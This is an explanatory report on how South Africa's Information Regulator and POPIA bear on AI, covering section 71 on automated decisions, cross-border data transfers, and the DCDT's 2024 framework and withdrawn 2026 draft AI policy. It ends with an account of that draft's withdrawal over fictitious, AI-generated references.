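# South Africa's Information Regulator and the national AI policy

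## What is the Information Regulator, and what can it already do about AI?

The Information Regulator is South Africa's data protection authority. It enforces the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), which sets rules for anyone who handles information about people, and the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA), which gives people a right to records that public and private bodies hold. South Africa has no AI law, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), which leads national AI policy, is rewriting the draft policy. For now, POPIA is the statute that comes closest to regulating AI.

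The Regulator was formally established in December 2016, according to the law firm Werksmans in *The regulator is watching* (2026). Its powers under POPIA came later. Most of the Act took effect in July 2020, and enforcement began on 1 July 2021, after organisations had been given a year to comply.

South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013) makes the Regulator independent, "subject only to the Constitution and to the law", and accountable to the National Assembly. It has a chairperson and four other members. The President appoints them on the Assembly's recommendation for up to five years at a time, and can remove a member only after the Assembly resolves that the member should be removed for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence. Public servants, members of Parliament and party office-bearers may not serve. Parliament approves the Regulator's budget each year. Fines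 go to the National Revenue Fund, so the Regulator has no financial incentive to impose them.

The DCDT has no role in appointing the Regulator's members, funding it or holding it to account. "The Minister" in POPIA means the minister of justice, who sets members' pay in consultation with the finance minister and receives some of the Regulator's reports. This separation has a practical purpose, because the DCDT is a public body bound by POPIA and the Regulator may one day have to investigate it.

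### The conditions for lawful processing

POPIA binds the "responsible party", whoever decides why and how to process personal information. The "data subject" is the person the information is about. Processing covers almost anything done with information, including collecting, storing, merging, linking and using it. Gathering customers' chat logs to train a model is therefore processing, and so is feeding an applicant's payslip into one. The Act applies to a foreign company if it uses equipment in South Africa for more than passing data through. It does not apply to information stripped of everything that identifies a person, unless someone can restore the link to that person.

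POPIA sets eight conditions for lawful processing: accountability, processing limitation, purpose specification, further processing limitation, information quality, openness, security safeguards and data subject participation. All eight apply to AI systems that use personal information, though some are much harder for these systems to meet than others.

The purpose requirement is probably the hardest to meet. An organisation must collect personal information for a specific, explicitly defined purpose, and any later use must be compatible with it. Compatibility depends on how the old and new purposes relate, the nature of the information, the consequences for the person, how the information was collected and any contract between the parties. A retailer that collected order histories to deliver parcels, and now wants to train a model on them, would have to show that the new use is compatible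 or ask its customers for consent. An exception for information that people have deliberately made public themselves would cover some of what developers copy from the web, but not, for instance, what a neighbour has posted about someone.

Minimality, part of the processing limitation condition, requires information to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for its purpose. Developers of large models usually want as much data as they can get, and a general-purpose model has no narrow purpose that could be used to judge whether the data is excessive.

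A responsible party may not keep records longer than their purpose requires, unless a law, a contract, consent or its own reasonable and lawful needs justify it. It must then de-identify the records or destroy them so that nobody can reconstruct them. Tshepo Boikanyo, the Regulator's executive for POPIA, has said that AI models may keep data beyond its purpose. Someone can delete rows from a database, but removing one person's contribution from a trained model is difficult because what the model has learned is spread across its parameters. Anyone who has used a record to make a decision about a person must also keep it long enough for that person to ask for it, which would oblige the user of an automated system to keep the inputs.

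Openness requires the responsible party to take reasonable steps to tell people what information it is collecting, from what source and why. It must tell them before collecting information directly from them, or as soon as reasonably practicable if it collects the information elsewhere. A developer that has copied millions of web pages will presumably rely on the exemption for cases where notice "is not reasonably practicable", but the Act does not specify how much effort is enough. Pansy Tlakula, the Regulator's chairperson, has acknowledged that current technology raises questions about compliance and about privacy by default (Mzekandaba, *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*, 2026).

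### Automated decisions under section 71

Unlike the eight conditions, which govern information, section 71 governs decisions. It is the closest thing in South African law to a rule written for AI. Leipsig's *Regulating Automated Decision-Making* compares section 71 with its counterpart in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

Section 71 of POPIA starts by prohibiting decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing of their personal information, where the processing is meant to build a profile of them. The Act's examples of what a profile may cover include performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences and conduct. Software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance plainly profiles them, but section 71 does not apply to software that transcribes a phone call, because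 it profiles nobody. POPIA does not define "solely" or "profile".

The decision must also either have legal consequences for the person, as when a system cancels a contract, or affect the person "to a substantial degree". An unwelcome film recommendation would do neither.

The section has two exceptions. The first covers decisions connected with concluding or carrying out a contract, provided that the person got what they asked for or the responsible party has taken "appropriate measures" to protect their legitimate interests. Those measures must let the person make representations about the decision and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to make those representations worthwhile. The second covers decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies its own appropriate measures. Consent is not an exception, and the section does not expressly require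 a human being to take the decision again.

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a home loan. A scoring system takes her income, her account history and her existing debts, returns a score below the bank's threshold and sends her a refusal. No employee looks at the file. The system has profiled her creditworthiness, which the section names expressly, and losing a home loan affects her substantially on any ordinary reading. So the prohibition applies unless the bank can find an exception. The decision did concern the conclusion of a contract, but she did not get what she asked for. The bank must therefore let her make representations and explain the logic of the score well enough for her to do so. Had the system approved the loan on the terms she wanted, the bank would have owed her neither. (An approval at a higher interest rate than she applied for is a harder case.)

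The bank might instead rely on a code of conduct. The banking industry's POPIA code took effect on 4 November 2022, according to Banking Association South Africa's *Annual Report* (2026) on the code. POPIA includes safeguards for automated decisions among the things codes are to specify. If the code's measures are appropriate and govern the decision, she gets whatever protection the code provides.

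Section 71 may not apply if a bank employee signs off the refusal. If the employee reads the applicant's file, weighs her payslips against the score and has the authority to overrule it, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. She then loses her right under the section to make representations and to learn the logic of the processing. If the employee approves two hundred refusals in a morning without opening a file, the answer is less clear. The bank would say that a human made the decision. The applicant could reply that the test is what the decision was based on, and that a signature adds nothing to that basis. Her reading seems better, but the Act does not specify how much human involvement is enough, and a bank that wants to avoid explaining its model has a reason to test the point.

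In either case, she can still ask what information the bank holds about her and request correction of anything inaccurate, out of date or misleading.

### Powers that bear on AI

Anyone may complain to the Regulator, and it may also open an investigation unprompted. It can summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and, with a warrant, search premises. On request or on its own initiative, it can carry out an "assessment" of whether an organisation's processing complies with POPIA. This may be the more useful tool for AI, because people seldom know that a model has scored them and so don't know to complain.

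If the Regulator finds a breach, it can serve an enforcement notice, which orders the organisation to take specified steps or to stop processing information for a given purpose. An order to stop processing could effectively shut down an AI model that depends on that information. The organisation has 30 days to appeal to the High Court, and an appeal suspends the notice unless the Regulator has declared the matter urgent.

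The Regulator may fine an organisation up to R10 million, but only for an alleged offence. Failing to comply with an enforcement notice is an offence, but breaching section 71 or one of the eight conditions generally is not an offence in itself. A bank that had refused thousands of loans without explanation could therefore avoid a fine by starting to explain its decisions after it received a notice. Its customers could still sue for damages, without having to prove intent or negligence. An organisation that is fined can pay, arrange instalments or choose to stand trial instead. Conviction for the most serious offences carries up to ten years in prison.

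The Regulator can also act before any harm occurs. Organisations need its prior authorisation for certain processing of personal information, including for credit reporting, unless a code of conduct covers their sector. The Regulator may extend that requirement, by law or regulation, to other processing that "carries a particular risk" for people's legitimate interests. This appears to allow a form of advance approval for risky AI systems, although it would not cover a system that used no personal information. The Regulator has four weeks to decide whether to investigate and up to 13 more to complete an investigation. If it misses these deadlines, the organisation may go ahead.

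The Regulator can also issue codes of conduct, either at an industry's request or on its own initiative after consultation. A code can cover an industry or an activity, and it binds everyone in the class it names. The Regulator could therefore issue a code for automated recruitment or credit scoring without a new statute.

Under section 40, the Regulator's functions include examining proposed legislation and any "proposed policy of the Government that the Regulator considers may affect" the protection of personal information, and reporting the results to the minister of justice. The Regulator decides for itself whether a policy, such as one on AI, qualifies. Its report under this provision would not go to the department that wrote the AI policy, and the provision does not require the DCDT to wait for the report or follow it. Separately, the Regulator can advise any minister on POPIA and report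 to Parliament on policy matters that affect personal information.

### How the Regulator has used its powers

The Regulator has so far dealt mostly with leaks, unlawful publication and spam. According to Werksmans, the Regulator received over 3,800 complaints last year and has received more than 8,000 notifications of security compromises since enforcement began. None of the matters the firm describes depends on section 71.

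Information on the fines below comes from Mzekandaba's *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (2026), BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* (2026) and, for the First National Bank fine, Mzekandaba's *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* (2026).

| Body | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice and Constitutional Development | R5 million, July 2023 | In dispute |
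| Department of Basic Education | R5 million, December 2024 | High Court set it aside; Regulator seeking to appeal |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Paid |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | R500,000 | Court cut it to R250,000; recovery under way |
| FT Rams Consulting | R100,000 | Still in process |
| First National Bank | R1 million, October 2026 | Notice issued 26 October 2026 |

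The first six come to R10.8 million, of which the Regulator had reported R200,000 as paid by the start of September 2026.

Part of the explanation is that an enforcement notice gives its recipient time to comply. The justice department, whose minister the Regulator reports to, lost roughly 1,200 files in a cyberattack in 2021, but according to BusinessTech it was fined only because it did not respond to the enforcement notice within the 31-day deadline. Most public bodies comply in time, Tlakula told Mzekandaba, and "once they comply, we cannot move forward with the fine". She called this grace period the weakness in POPIA. She was speaking of public bodies, but the Act makes no such distinction, so a private company that deploys an unlawful AI system would get the same chance to comply. The Regulator is considering a proposal to Parliament for immediate fines on the European model.

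Courts may also reduce a fine. In Blouberg, a complaint concerned a staff member's personal information on the municipality's website. The municipality did not comply with the enforcement notice or pay the fine, and the Information Regulator (2026) obtained a High Court order in early April 2026. Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026) explains that the court halved the fine because the case involved one data subject, the municipality had taken corrective steps, and it was a first violation. It would be harder to justify a reduction on the first ground if a faulty scoring model had been used to assess thousands of people.

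The Regulator fined First National Bank more quickly. A fault in the bank's mobile app exposed the personal information of 88 home loan applicants to 696 unauthorised people, and for nine of the applicants this included account numbers. The Regulator issued the enforcement notice and the R1 million fine on the same day, Mzekandaba reports. It could do so because POPIA makes serious mishandling of account numbers an offence in its own right, even if no notice has been ignored. Unlawful profiling is not an offence in its own right, so the Regulator can fine an organisation for it only after the organisation ignores an enforcement notice.

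The Regulator's most serious defeat concerned the results of matric, the school-leaving examination, which the Department of Basic Education publishes in newspapers by examination number. After an assessment, the Regulator found the practice unlawful and served an enforcement notice on 18 November 2024, according to SAnews's *Regulator studying court decision on publication of matric results* (2025). The R5 million fine followed in December. On 12 December 2025 a full bench of the Pretoria High Court set aside both the notice and the fine. It found that examination numbers alone did not identify individual learners, according to Inside Education's *Court rules matric results can still be published*. The Regulator had argued that pupils would memorise one another's numbers, but the court thought this unrealistic, the Daily Dispatch reported in *Court upholds public release of matric results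 using exam numbers* (2025).

The High Court refused leave to appeal in June 2026. Werksmans note that by 31 August the Regulator had applied directly to the Supreme Court of Appeal. The department may keep publishing in the meantime. The outcome could matter for AI well beyond schools. Developers often replace names with numbers before they train a model on people's records, and POPIA covers such records only if someone could still identify the people in them by a reasonably foreseeable method. The more readily courts accept that these numbers don't identify people, the more training data falls outside the Act and the Regulator's reach.

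## What did the 2024 AI framework and the data and cloud policy say about data protection and regulators?

The DCDT published two policy documents relevant to AI in 2024, and neither changed the Regulator's powers. The National Policy on Data and Cloud appeared in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, on 31 May. A framework for a national AI policy followed in August.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) describes four stages of policy-making and belongs to the first. In that stage, officials study a problem and draft a policy. Committees of ministers, the forum of departmental directors-general and the Cabinet then approve it. Departments find the money and staff to carry it out, and finally they evaluate the results. The department called the framework "a first step" towards a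 national AI policy, and expected that policy to become the basis for regulations "and potentially an AI Act". The framework was therefore at least two steps away from anything a court could enforce.

The data and cloud policy was further along but, like the AI framework, it doesn't bind anyone as a statute does. The DCDT published it in line with section 3(1) of the Electronic Communications Act, according to *South Africa's new National Cloud and Data Policy* (Raath and Tayob, 2024). That section lets the communications minister make policy for the sector but not create offences. The policy's stated scope includes private companies and individual citizens, and many of its clauses use the word "shall", but it contains no penalties. A company that ignored it would break the law only where POPIA or another statute already required the same thing. The published policy also still needed the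 Cabinet's approval, according to Afriwise's *Data protection considerations in the National Policy on Data and Cloud*.

### From discussion document to framework

The DCDT's first attempt at an AI policy was a discussion document dated October 2023, which it presented at a government summit on 5 April 2024. According to Werksmans' *The AI National Policy*, the aim was to start a conversation between government and business that would lead to a national policy and some proposal for regulation. CIPESA, an organisation that works on digital policy in Africa, reported that the DCDT also proposed an expert advisory council and planned seminars in the provinces.

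The reception was mixed. Experts told Fin24 that the document was vague and full of errors, and that it made nobody responsible for achieving its goals (*'It should be completely reworked': Govt's first stab at AI plan slammed*, 2024). A key criticism, according to Pretorius, Ongeso and Valodia's *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (2024), was that the document did not mention the draft data and cloud policy, although the same department had written both.

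The framework came out in mid-August, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) took comments until the end of September, according to Werksmans. The framework did not fix either problem. It does not mention the data and cloud policy, which the DCDT had gazetted less than three months before, and it gives no named body a task. The DCDT's 2026 *Draft National AI Policy* says the department used the framework, 32 submissions on it and consultations within government to write the draft.

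### The framework on privacy and human oversight

The framework has twelve "strategic pillars". Four promote AI through skills, digital infrastructure, research and use in government. The other eight concern ethical guidelines, privacy, safety, explainability, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and cultural values. Each pillar consists of an aim and a few short bullet points.

Under the framework's privacy pillar, the DCDT would standardise how public and private bodies generate and use data, "strengthen existing data protection regulations", and ensure transparency about how AI systems use and store data. The framework's text names neither POPIA nor the Information Regulator, and it assigns the Regulator no specific task. It mentions regulators only as a group that will write rules for AI and will need a national policy to guide them.

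It is also unclear what strengthening data protection would involve. It would most obviously mean fixing the weaknesses already described, such as the grace period that protects offenders from fines and the undefined word "solely" in section 71, but the framework identifies neither. The DCDT could not have fixed them alone, because only Parliament can amend POPIA, and the justice minister and the Regulator hold the power to make regulations under it.

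The framework is more ambitious than existing law on human oversight. It would "ensure critical AI decisions involve human oversight (especially in Generative AI)". Section 71 lets a bank refuse a home loan using software alone, provided there are safeguards. If that is a "critical" decision, the framework would require a person to be involved from the start. But it does not define "critical" or specify whether the person must review the file or may simply approve the software's answer. The emphasis on generative AI is also odd, since credit scoring and similar systems seldom depend on it.

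The explainability pillar is also broader than section 71. Under it, users and "stakeholders" should be able to understand an AI system's decision criteria and use of data, even if a human took part in the decision. A borrower whose file a bank employee had reviewed would get an explanation under the framework, but probably not under section 71.

Another pillar includes a code of conduct for AI professionals but doesn't specify who would write or enforce it. The Regulator can already issue binding codes for industries that handle personal information, so a data scientist at a bank might have to follow codes from two bodies.

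The largest gap is that the DCDT did not decide whether existing regulators or a new body should enforce AI rules. The framework supports separate strategies for health, education and finance, which suggests several regulators, but it also mentions a possible AI Act, which could create a new one. In the DCDT's defence, its four-stage account puts the allocation of "clear responsibilities" in the third stage, after the Cabinet has approved a policy. Still, the choice of enforcer affects which rules are worth writing. For example, the Regulator could not enforce an explainability rule under POPIA against a system that used no personal information.

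### The data and cloud policy on regulators

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024) is mostly about storing and sharing data, and mentions AI only in passing. It matters for AI because it covers the data and computing power that AI systems run on. Unlike the framework, it refers to POPIA repeatedly and includes work that the Regulator would be responsible for.

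Most of that work is assigned to "data protection authorities" in general. They are to receive enough money and staff to investigate breaches, prosecute offenders "where applicable" and teach people their rights. They should also periodically assess how well government agencies, businesses and online platforms protect privacy. The DCDT was particularly concerned about apps and lenders that demand access to a phone's contacts and location, often without promising not to sell the information.

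The Regulator can already carry out such assessments under POPIA, so the policy would mainly add resources. But it contains no budget, and Parliament, not the DCDT, approves the Regulator's funding. State prosecutors, rather than the Regulator, handle prosecutions in court. The clause is best read as a statement that the DCDT thought the Regulator was under-resourced.

The policy names the Regulator only once, in its plans for implementation. A task team of government bodies, including the DCDT, Home Affairs and the State Security Agency (the intelligence service), would carry out the policy. The Regulator, which enforces data protection law, has no guaranteed seat on the team. It is listed with the statistics office and the Competition Commission among the bodies that "may be brought on board to advise on specific matters".

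In the data and cloud policy, the DCDT wrote that a single regulator to set standards for digital technologies "might not be feasible", because the technologies are varied and spread across many sectors. It said regulators in each sector should develop their own rules instead. The policy does not explain how those rules would fit with POPIA, which applies in every sector. It is still clearer about who should regulate than the AI framework that followed a few months later.

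Under one provision, which could directly affect AI developers, private companies "shall make data available for development purposes", within the limits of data protection law, so that government can improve services and start-ups can build products. POPIA's purpose requirement makes it difficult to share personal information this way. Companies would more likely remove everything that identifies their customers before sharing data, but the policy doesn't discuss this.

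### What changed after the 2021 draft

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2021) gave the state much more control over data than the final version did.

| Subject | 2021 draft | 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data that must stay in South Africa | All data identified as critical information infrastructure | Government data that concerns national security and sovereignty |
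| Citizens' data sent abroad | Permitted under POPIA, but a copy must stay in the country for law enforcement | Must comply with data protection law; no copy required |
| Ownership | Data generated in South Africa is the country's property; POPIA governs personal information | No general claim of ownership |
| Regulators | Review of mandates, with a view to a single data regulator under the communications minister | Sector regulators write their own rules |
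| Government data centres | New state centre that consolidates publicly funded ones | State IT agency obtains services from industry |

Two other changes matter more for privacy than the move away from state-owned data centres, which drew attention at the time, including in *State scraps plan for own cloud data centres* (Ndlovu, 2024). The copy requirement would have kept information about people available to the police simply because a company had sent it abroad, whatever the reason for collecting it. POPIA's purpose requirement, by contrast, ties the use of personal information to the reason it was collected.

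The single data regulator proposed in the 2021 draft could have threatened the Information Regulator's independence. The draft does not specify which bodies would merge, but it proposes combining institutions that regulate "information/data" and describes the Information Regulator as regulating the flow of personal information. The merged body would have reported to the communications minister, whereas the Information Regulator reports to the National Assembly.

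The 2021 draft also proposed a new advisory council that would consider an AI code of ethics. The DCDT kept the council in the final policy but removed that task, which might have been useful.

### Sending patient records to an AI service abroad

On personal information that leaves the country, the 2024 policy mostly defers to POPIA. Section 72 of POPIA prohibits a responsible party in South Africa from transferring personal information to a third party in a foreign country unless one of five grounds applies:

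- A law, binding corporate rules (privacy rules within a corporate group) or a binding agreement gives the information adequate protection in the recipient's hands.
- The person consents.
- The transfer is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person requested before making one.
- The transfer is necessary for a contract made in the person's interest.
- The transfer benefits the person, who would probably consent but cannot practicably be asked.

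Suppose a hospital in Durban wants to send patients' scans and medical histories to an overseas company whose AI model looks for signs of disease. Fasken's *Protecting Health Information* (2026) explains that health information is "special personal information", which POPIA generally prohibits anyone from processing, with some exceptions. One exception lets hospitals process it where this is necessary to treat the patient or run the institution. Using the model to read a patient's scan fits that exception, but letting the company train its next product on the scan probably does not.

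The hospital must then satisfy section 72. It could rely on the first ground if the company's home country has a data protection law with principles "substantially similar" to POPIA's conditions, including limits on passing the records to yet another country. In the European Union, the European Commission can decide for everyone whether a foreign law is good enough. POPIA doesn't give any official body that task, so the hospital and its lawyers must decide, according to Coetzee (2024) in *Cross-Border Data Flows and the Protection of Personal Information Act*.

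Alternatively, the hospital can sign a contract that obliges the AI company to protect the records much as POPIA does, though the Act offers no pre-approved clauses to copy. A contract also can't stop the company's own government from demanding the records. The EU's highest court has held that organisations using standard clauses must still make sure that protection in the destination country is adequate. Coetzee writes that section 72, read literally, does not seem to require this, but South African courts have not yet ruled on the question. If the company misuses the records, the patient's claim is normally against the hospital, because she is not a party to the contract.

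To rely on consent, which looks simpler, the hospital would have to tell the patient which information is going where, to whom and why, and she must be free to refuse. Someone waiting for a diagnosis may not feel free to do so. Coetzee expects many organisations to use consent to avoid the harder work of securing adequate protection, and doubts that they can rely on it in the long run.

The contract grounds apply only if the transfer is necessary. If the hospital's own radiologist could read the scan, the hospital would struggle to show that sending it abroad was necessary to treat the patient. The last ground would cover an unconscious stroke patient whose scan must be read within minutes. It would not cover uploading ten years of scans to improve the model, because that benefits the company and perhaps future patients rather than the people in the scans.

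An organisation needs the Information Regulator's prior authorisation to send special personal information, or any personal information about children, to a foreign recipient without adequate protection. The Regulator's *Guidance Note on Application for Prior Authorisation* (2024) tells organisations to check whether a law, corporate rules or a binding agreement protects the information. On that reading, a hospital with a strong contract can send the records without applying, but one that has only its patients' consent must apply first, because consent does not protect the records once they are abroad. The hospital would need to apply only once for the same kind of processing, but it should do so well before the stroke patient arrives.

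Failing to notify the Regulator is an offence in itself, punishable by a fine, up to 12 months in prison, or both. The Regulator may instead impose an administrative fine without first serving an enforcement notice. A hospital that never applied because it wrongly decided its contract was adequate might have committed the offence.

Newer rules on health information don't change this analysis. The Information Regulator's *Regulations under Section 112(2)(c) of the Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2026) repeat the requirements of section 72 for insurers, medical schemes, pension funds, employers and several others. The list doesn't include hospitals as providers of care, but a hospital would be covered as an employer if it sent its staff's health information abroad.

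The data and cloud policy adds little for the hospital. A public hospital might ask whether its records are government data that must stay in the country. Patient records do not ordinarily concern national security, so they could probably leave. However, the policy confusingly defines government data as data that could be made accessible "without any restrictions for usage and distribution", which fits neither patient records nor state secrets. The DCDT also set out criteria for data-sharing agreements with other countries and mentioned health as a likely subject. Such an agreement would satisfy section 72 only if it placed adequate duties on the company receiving the records.

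The DCDT wanted data to move across borders because multinational companies in South Africa depend on such transfers. Section 72 may work against that aim. Commentators cited by Coetzee fear that organisations unable to judge foreign law will keep their data in South Africa, at greater cost. She recommends that Parliament revise the section or that the Regulator issue guidance on it. In its 2024 guidance note, the Regulator tells exporters to assess the protection abroad, but the note contains neither a list of adequate countries nor a model contract. The Regulator could publish both without waiting for a national AI policy.

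## What role did the 2026 draft AI policy give the Regulator, and where does the policy stand now?

The 2026 draft policy would have left the Information Regulator in charge of data privacy in AI but given it no new powers. It would also have created seven new bodies, including a dedicated AI regulator. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026, and the communications minister announced its withdrawal 16 days later. The department is now rewriting it.

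### The February briefing and the seven new bodies

The DCDT briefed Parliament's communications committee on 24 February 2026, shortly before the draft went to Cabinet. Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general, told MPs that "in some instances" AI was "not going to be regulated by one entity". ICASA, which regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and postal services, would be one of the regulators. *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the department had also spoken to the Information Regulator and others about the areas each would cover. The law firm Baker McKenzie understood this as a decision not to create a single AI regulator, and told businesses to expect oversight from existing authorities.

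The text published six weeks later was different. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed seven new bodies:

- a National AI Commission, or Office, to coordinate policy and monitor progress
- an AI Ethics Board to enforce "ethical governance", including on bias, privacy and fairness
- an AI Regulatory Authority to monitor compliance, audit AI systems and issue certifications
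- an AI Ombudsperson Office, where people could challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress
- an AI Insurance Superfund, modelled on the state's Road Accident Fund, to compensate people when it is hard to determine who is liable
- a National AI Safety Institute to research AI safety and publish guidelines
- an Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre to track service delivery across government and society

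Mashologu's statement was technically compatible with the draft, since several regulators would have shared the work. But neither Mzekandaba's nor Baker McKenzie's account of the briefing mentions an AI Regulatory Authority. A company that had prepared for oversight by existing regulators would also have faced a new one with a mandate across the whole economy.

The DCDT called the draft a "work-in-progress" and deliberately left some of its wording open so that industry and experts could help define terms. But the timetable was already out of date, because the department planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft appeared. It planned to start designing the new institutions and finding money for them in 2026/27.

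### What the Regulator would have done

The 2026 draft repeatedly names the Regulator and POPIA, neither of which the 2024 framework mentioned. The draft's reference list includes comments the Regulator submitted on the framework in 2024.

Under section 4.5 of the draft, the Regulator's main role is to oversee data protection and privacy in AI applications and help ensure that AI systems comply with POPIA and PAIA. Most of this restates existing law. The reference to PAIA is useful because access to records matters for AI too. For example, a journalist might ask a government department for its audit of an algorithm that screens grant applications. The Regulator would also safeguard citizens' data through "any other relevant legislation", but a policy cannot give it powers under statutes that other bodies enforce.

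Elsewhere in the draft, the DCDT called for privacy impact assessments, data protection "by design and default" and "strict enforcement" of POPIA's eight conditions. It also promised to build expertise in regulatory bodies but did not set a budget for this. None of these measures would have removed the main obstacle to strict enforcement, which is the grace period that lets most offenders avoid fines.

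The draft also gave the Regulator a seat in a National AI Regulatory Forum, which would coordinate oversight, standards and ethical guidance. The other members would be ICASA, the Competition Commission, the Reserve Bank, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA), the trade department and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body. Each regulator would keep its own field, and the Regulator's would be data privacy.

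The list of members for the forum meant to coordinate AI regulators omits the proposed AI Regulatory Authority, which would have been the only regulator devoted to AI. It also omits the Human Rights Commission, although the draft assigns the Commission to monitor AI for compliance with human rights law. The draft contains no procedure for settling disagreements between members.

The DCDT would have coordinated the forum, so the Regulator could have had to investigate the department coordinating its own forum, for example if the DCDT trained a chatbot on citizens' records without a lawful basis. POPIA protects the Regulator's independence, so the forum could not have ordered it to drop the case, but the draft has no rule requiring the department to step aside.

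The draft would have given more new responsibilities to ICASA than to the Regulator. ICASA would have required its licensees to assess the impact of high-risk algorithms. It would also have carried out algorithmic audits and run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. The two bodies would have worked together to keep the AI systems of network operators and broadcasters in line with POPIA, but the draft does not specify which would take the lead if a mobile network profiled its customers unlawfully.

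### Misinformation

The draft's safety and security measures propose a task that fits the Regulator badly. The government would "strengthen the work of the Information Regulator" against misinformation, disinformation and "other harmful online practices". The word "strengthen" implies that the Regulator already does this work, but neither POPIA nor PAIA gives it a general power to judge whether statements are true.

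The Regulator might be able to act under POPIA against a fake video of a real candidate taking a bribe, because the video uses her face and voice and POPIA's information quality condition concerns accuracy. It would have no basis for acting on a false post claiming that polling stations have closed early, because the post contains no personal information. The DCDT could not extend the Regulator's mandate through a policy. Parliament could do so by statute, but it would then have to decide how far a privacy regulator should police speech.

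The draft promises "clear technical and legal recourse" against deepfakes and defamatory AI in the same passage, but doesn't specify who would provide it. Helping people depicted in deepfakes would have been a narrower task for the Regulator, and much closer to its existing powers.

### Contradictions in the text

The draft is inconsistent about the name of the AI Regulatory Authority. Section 4.6 proposes an "Authority", but section 4.7 refers to an "AI Regulatory Council" that would be established with the Commission and the Ethics Board, and later sections return to "Authority". The two are probably the same body, since both would monitor compliance. But the names suggest different powers, because an authority usually has power over the organisations it oversees, whereas a council may only coordinate or advise.

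The draft doesn't describe the Authority's legal powers or give its legal form. It suggests that the Commission and the Ethics Board could be non-profit companies, with varying degrees of independence from the DCDT. It mentions legislation only as an "option". Without a statute, the Authority could not have forced a bank to open its scoring model to auditors, whereas the Regulator already has statutory powers to investigate.

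The draft is also unclear about who would handle certification. The Authority would issue certifications, but another part of the draft calls for "an independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes AI applications. This body could be the Authority or an eighth new body. A third passage suggests licences for high-risk AI, which would involve standards bodies.

The most serious contradiction for the Regulator concerns personal data. In a passage on start-ups, the DCDT wrote that "non-private/non-regulated data" must be treated as a public good. In the next sentence, it said the same of "local personal data", because such data provides market intelligence and other advantages. Public institutions would be compensated for helping to develop data ecosystems, but the passage offers nothing to the people whose information makes the data valuable.

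If a city's ten years of household electricity bills are a public good, a start-up should be able to train a model on them to predict which families will fall behind on payments. But the city collected the information to charge for electricity, and under POPIA any further use must be compatible with that purpose unless an exception applies. The Regulator could not both enforce this requirement strictly and treat the bills as a shared resource. Removing everything that identifies the households would reconcile the two aims, but the draft specifically recommends anonymisation only for children's data.

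### The refused home loan under the draft

The draft would have given some protection to the woman whose bank used software to refuse her a home loan. It treats credit scoring as high-risk. The bank would have had to tell her in plain language that an AI system had affected her, give her an understandable explanation and name an official or entity accountable for the system. Section 71 already requires an explanation in some cases, but the draft's wording is broader and also covers decisions that are not fully automated.

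She would also have had many places to take her complaint.

| Body | What it could do under the draft |
|---|---|
| Information Regulator | Investigate the refusal under POPIA, including section 71 |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Hear her challenge and provide redress |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit the scoring system for fairness |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
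| Human Rights Commission | Address bias in the system |
| Reserve Bank and FSCA | Oversee AI in financial technology |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate her if liability is hard to determine |

She could have gone to the Ombudsperson, the Regulator, or both. The Ombudsperson seems the natural first choice, because it is the only new body with an express duty to hear challenges from individuals. But anyone can already complain to the Regulator under POPIA, and the policy could not have removed that right. The draft does not require either body to wait for the other, and it does not specify whether the Ombudsperson could order the bank to reconsider.

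The Regulator might also find that the bank had explained its model well enough to satisfy section 71, while the Ombudsperson found the refusal unfair. Or the Authority might certify the model as fair before the Regulator ordered the bank to stop using it. The Regulator's order would legally prevail because it rests on a statute, while the certificate would rest only on a policy, but neither the bank nor the applicant could learn this from the draft. The draft gives the DCDT a role in resolving disagreements between sectors over their AI strategies, but not disagreements over individual complaints. Werksmans warned of "turf disputes" for this reason.

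The Ombudsperson could have made a real difference to borrowers whose refusals a bank employee had signed off without reading the file. In those cases, the bank could argue that section 71 did not apply. The Ombudsperson would have heard challenges to "AI-driven" decisions, a term that seems wide enough to include a refusal that a human merely approved. The superfund would probably have helped less. A claim under POPIA does not require proof of fault, so liability for a breach by an identifiable bank should not be especially hard to determine.

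The draft also leaves out the National Credit Regulator, which supervises lenders under the National Credit Act. It may be the first regulator a borrower would think of after being refused a loan.

### How the draft was withdrawn

On 24 April, two weeks after publication, News24 reported that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". As many as six of the draft's 67 references were AI hallucinations, according to *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

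Communications minister Solly Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April. An internal inquiry had confirmed the fictitious sources, and he said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", as reported in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

Malatsi and his officials told the communications committee on 26 May that undeclared use of AI, weak checks and gaps in the department's skills were to blame. Director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani traced the fake references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. By then the department had suspended two officials as a precaution. ITWeb reported that the committee was not satisfied with the explanation. Malatsi gave a fuller account in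 September, which Whitehead (2026) covered in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

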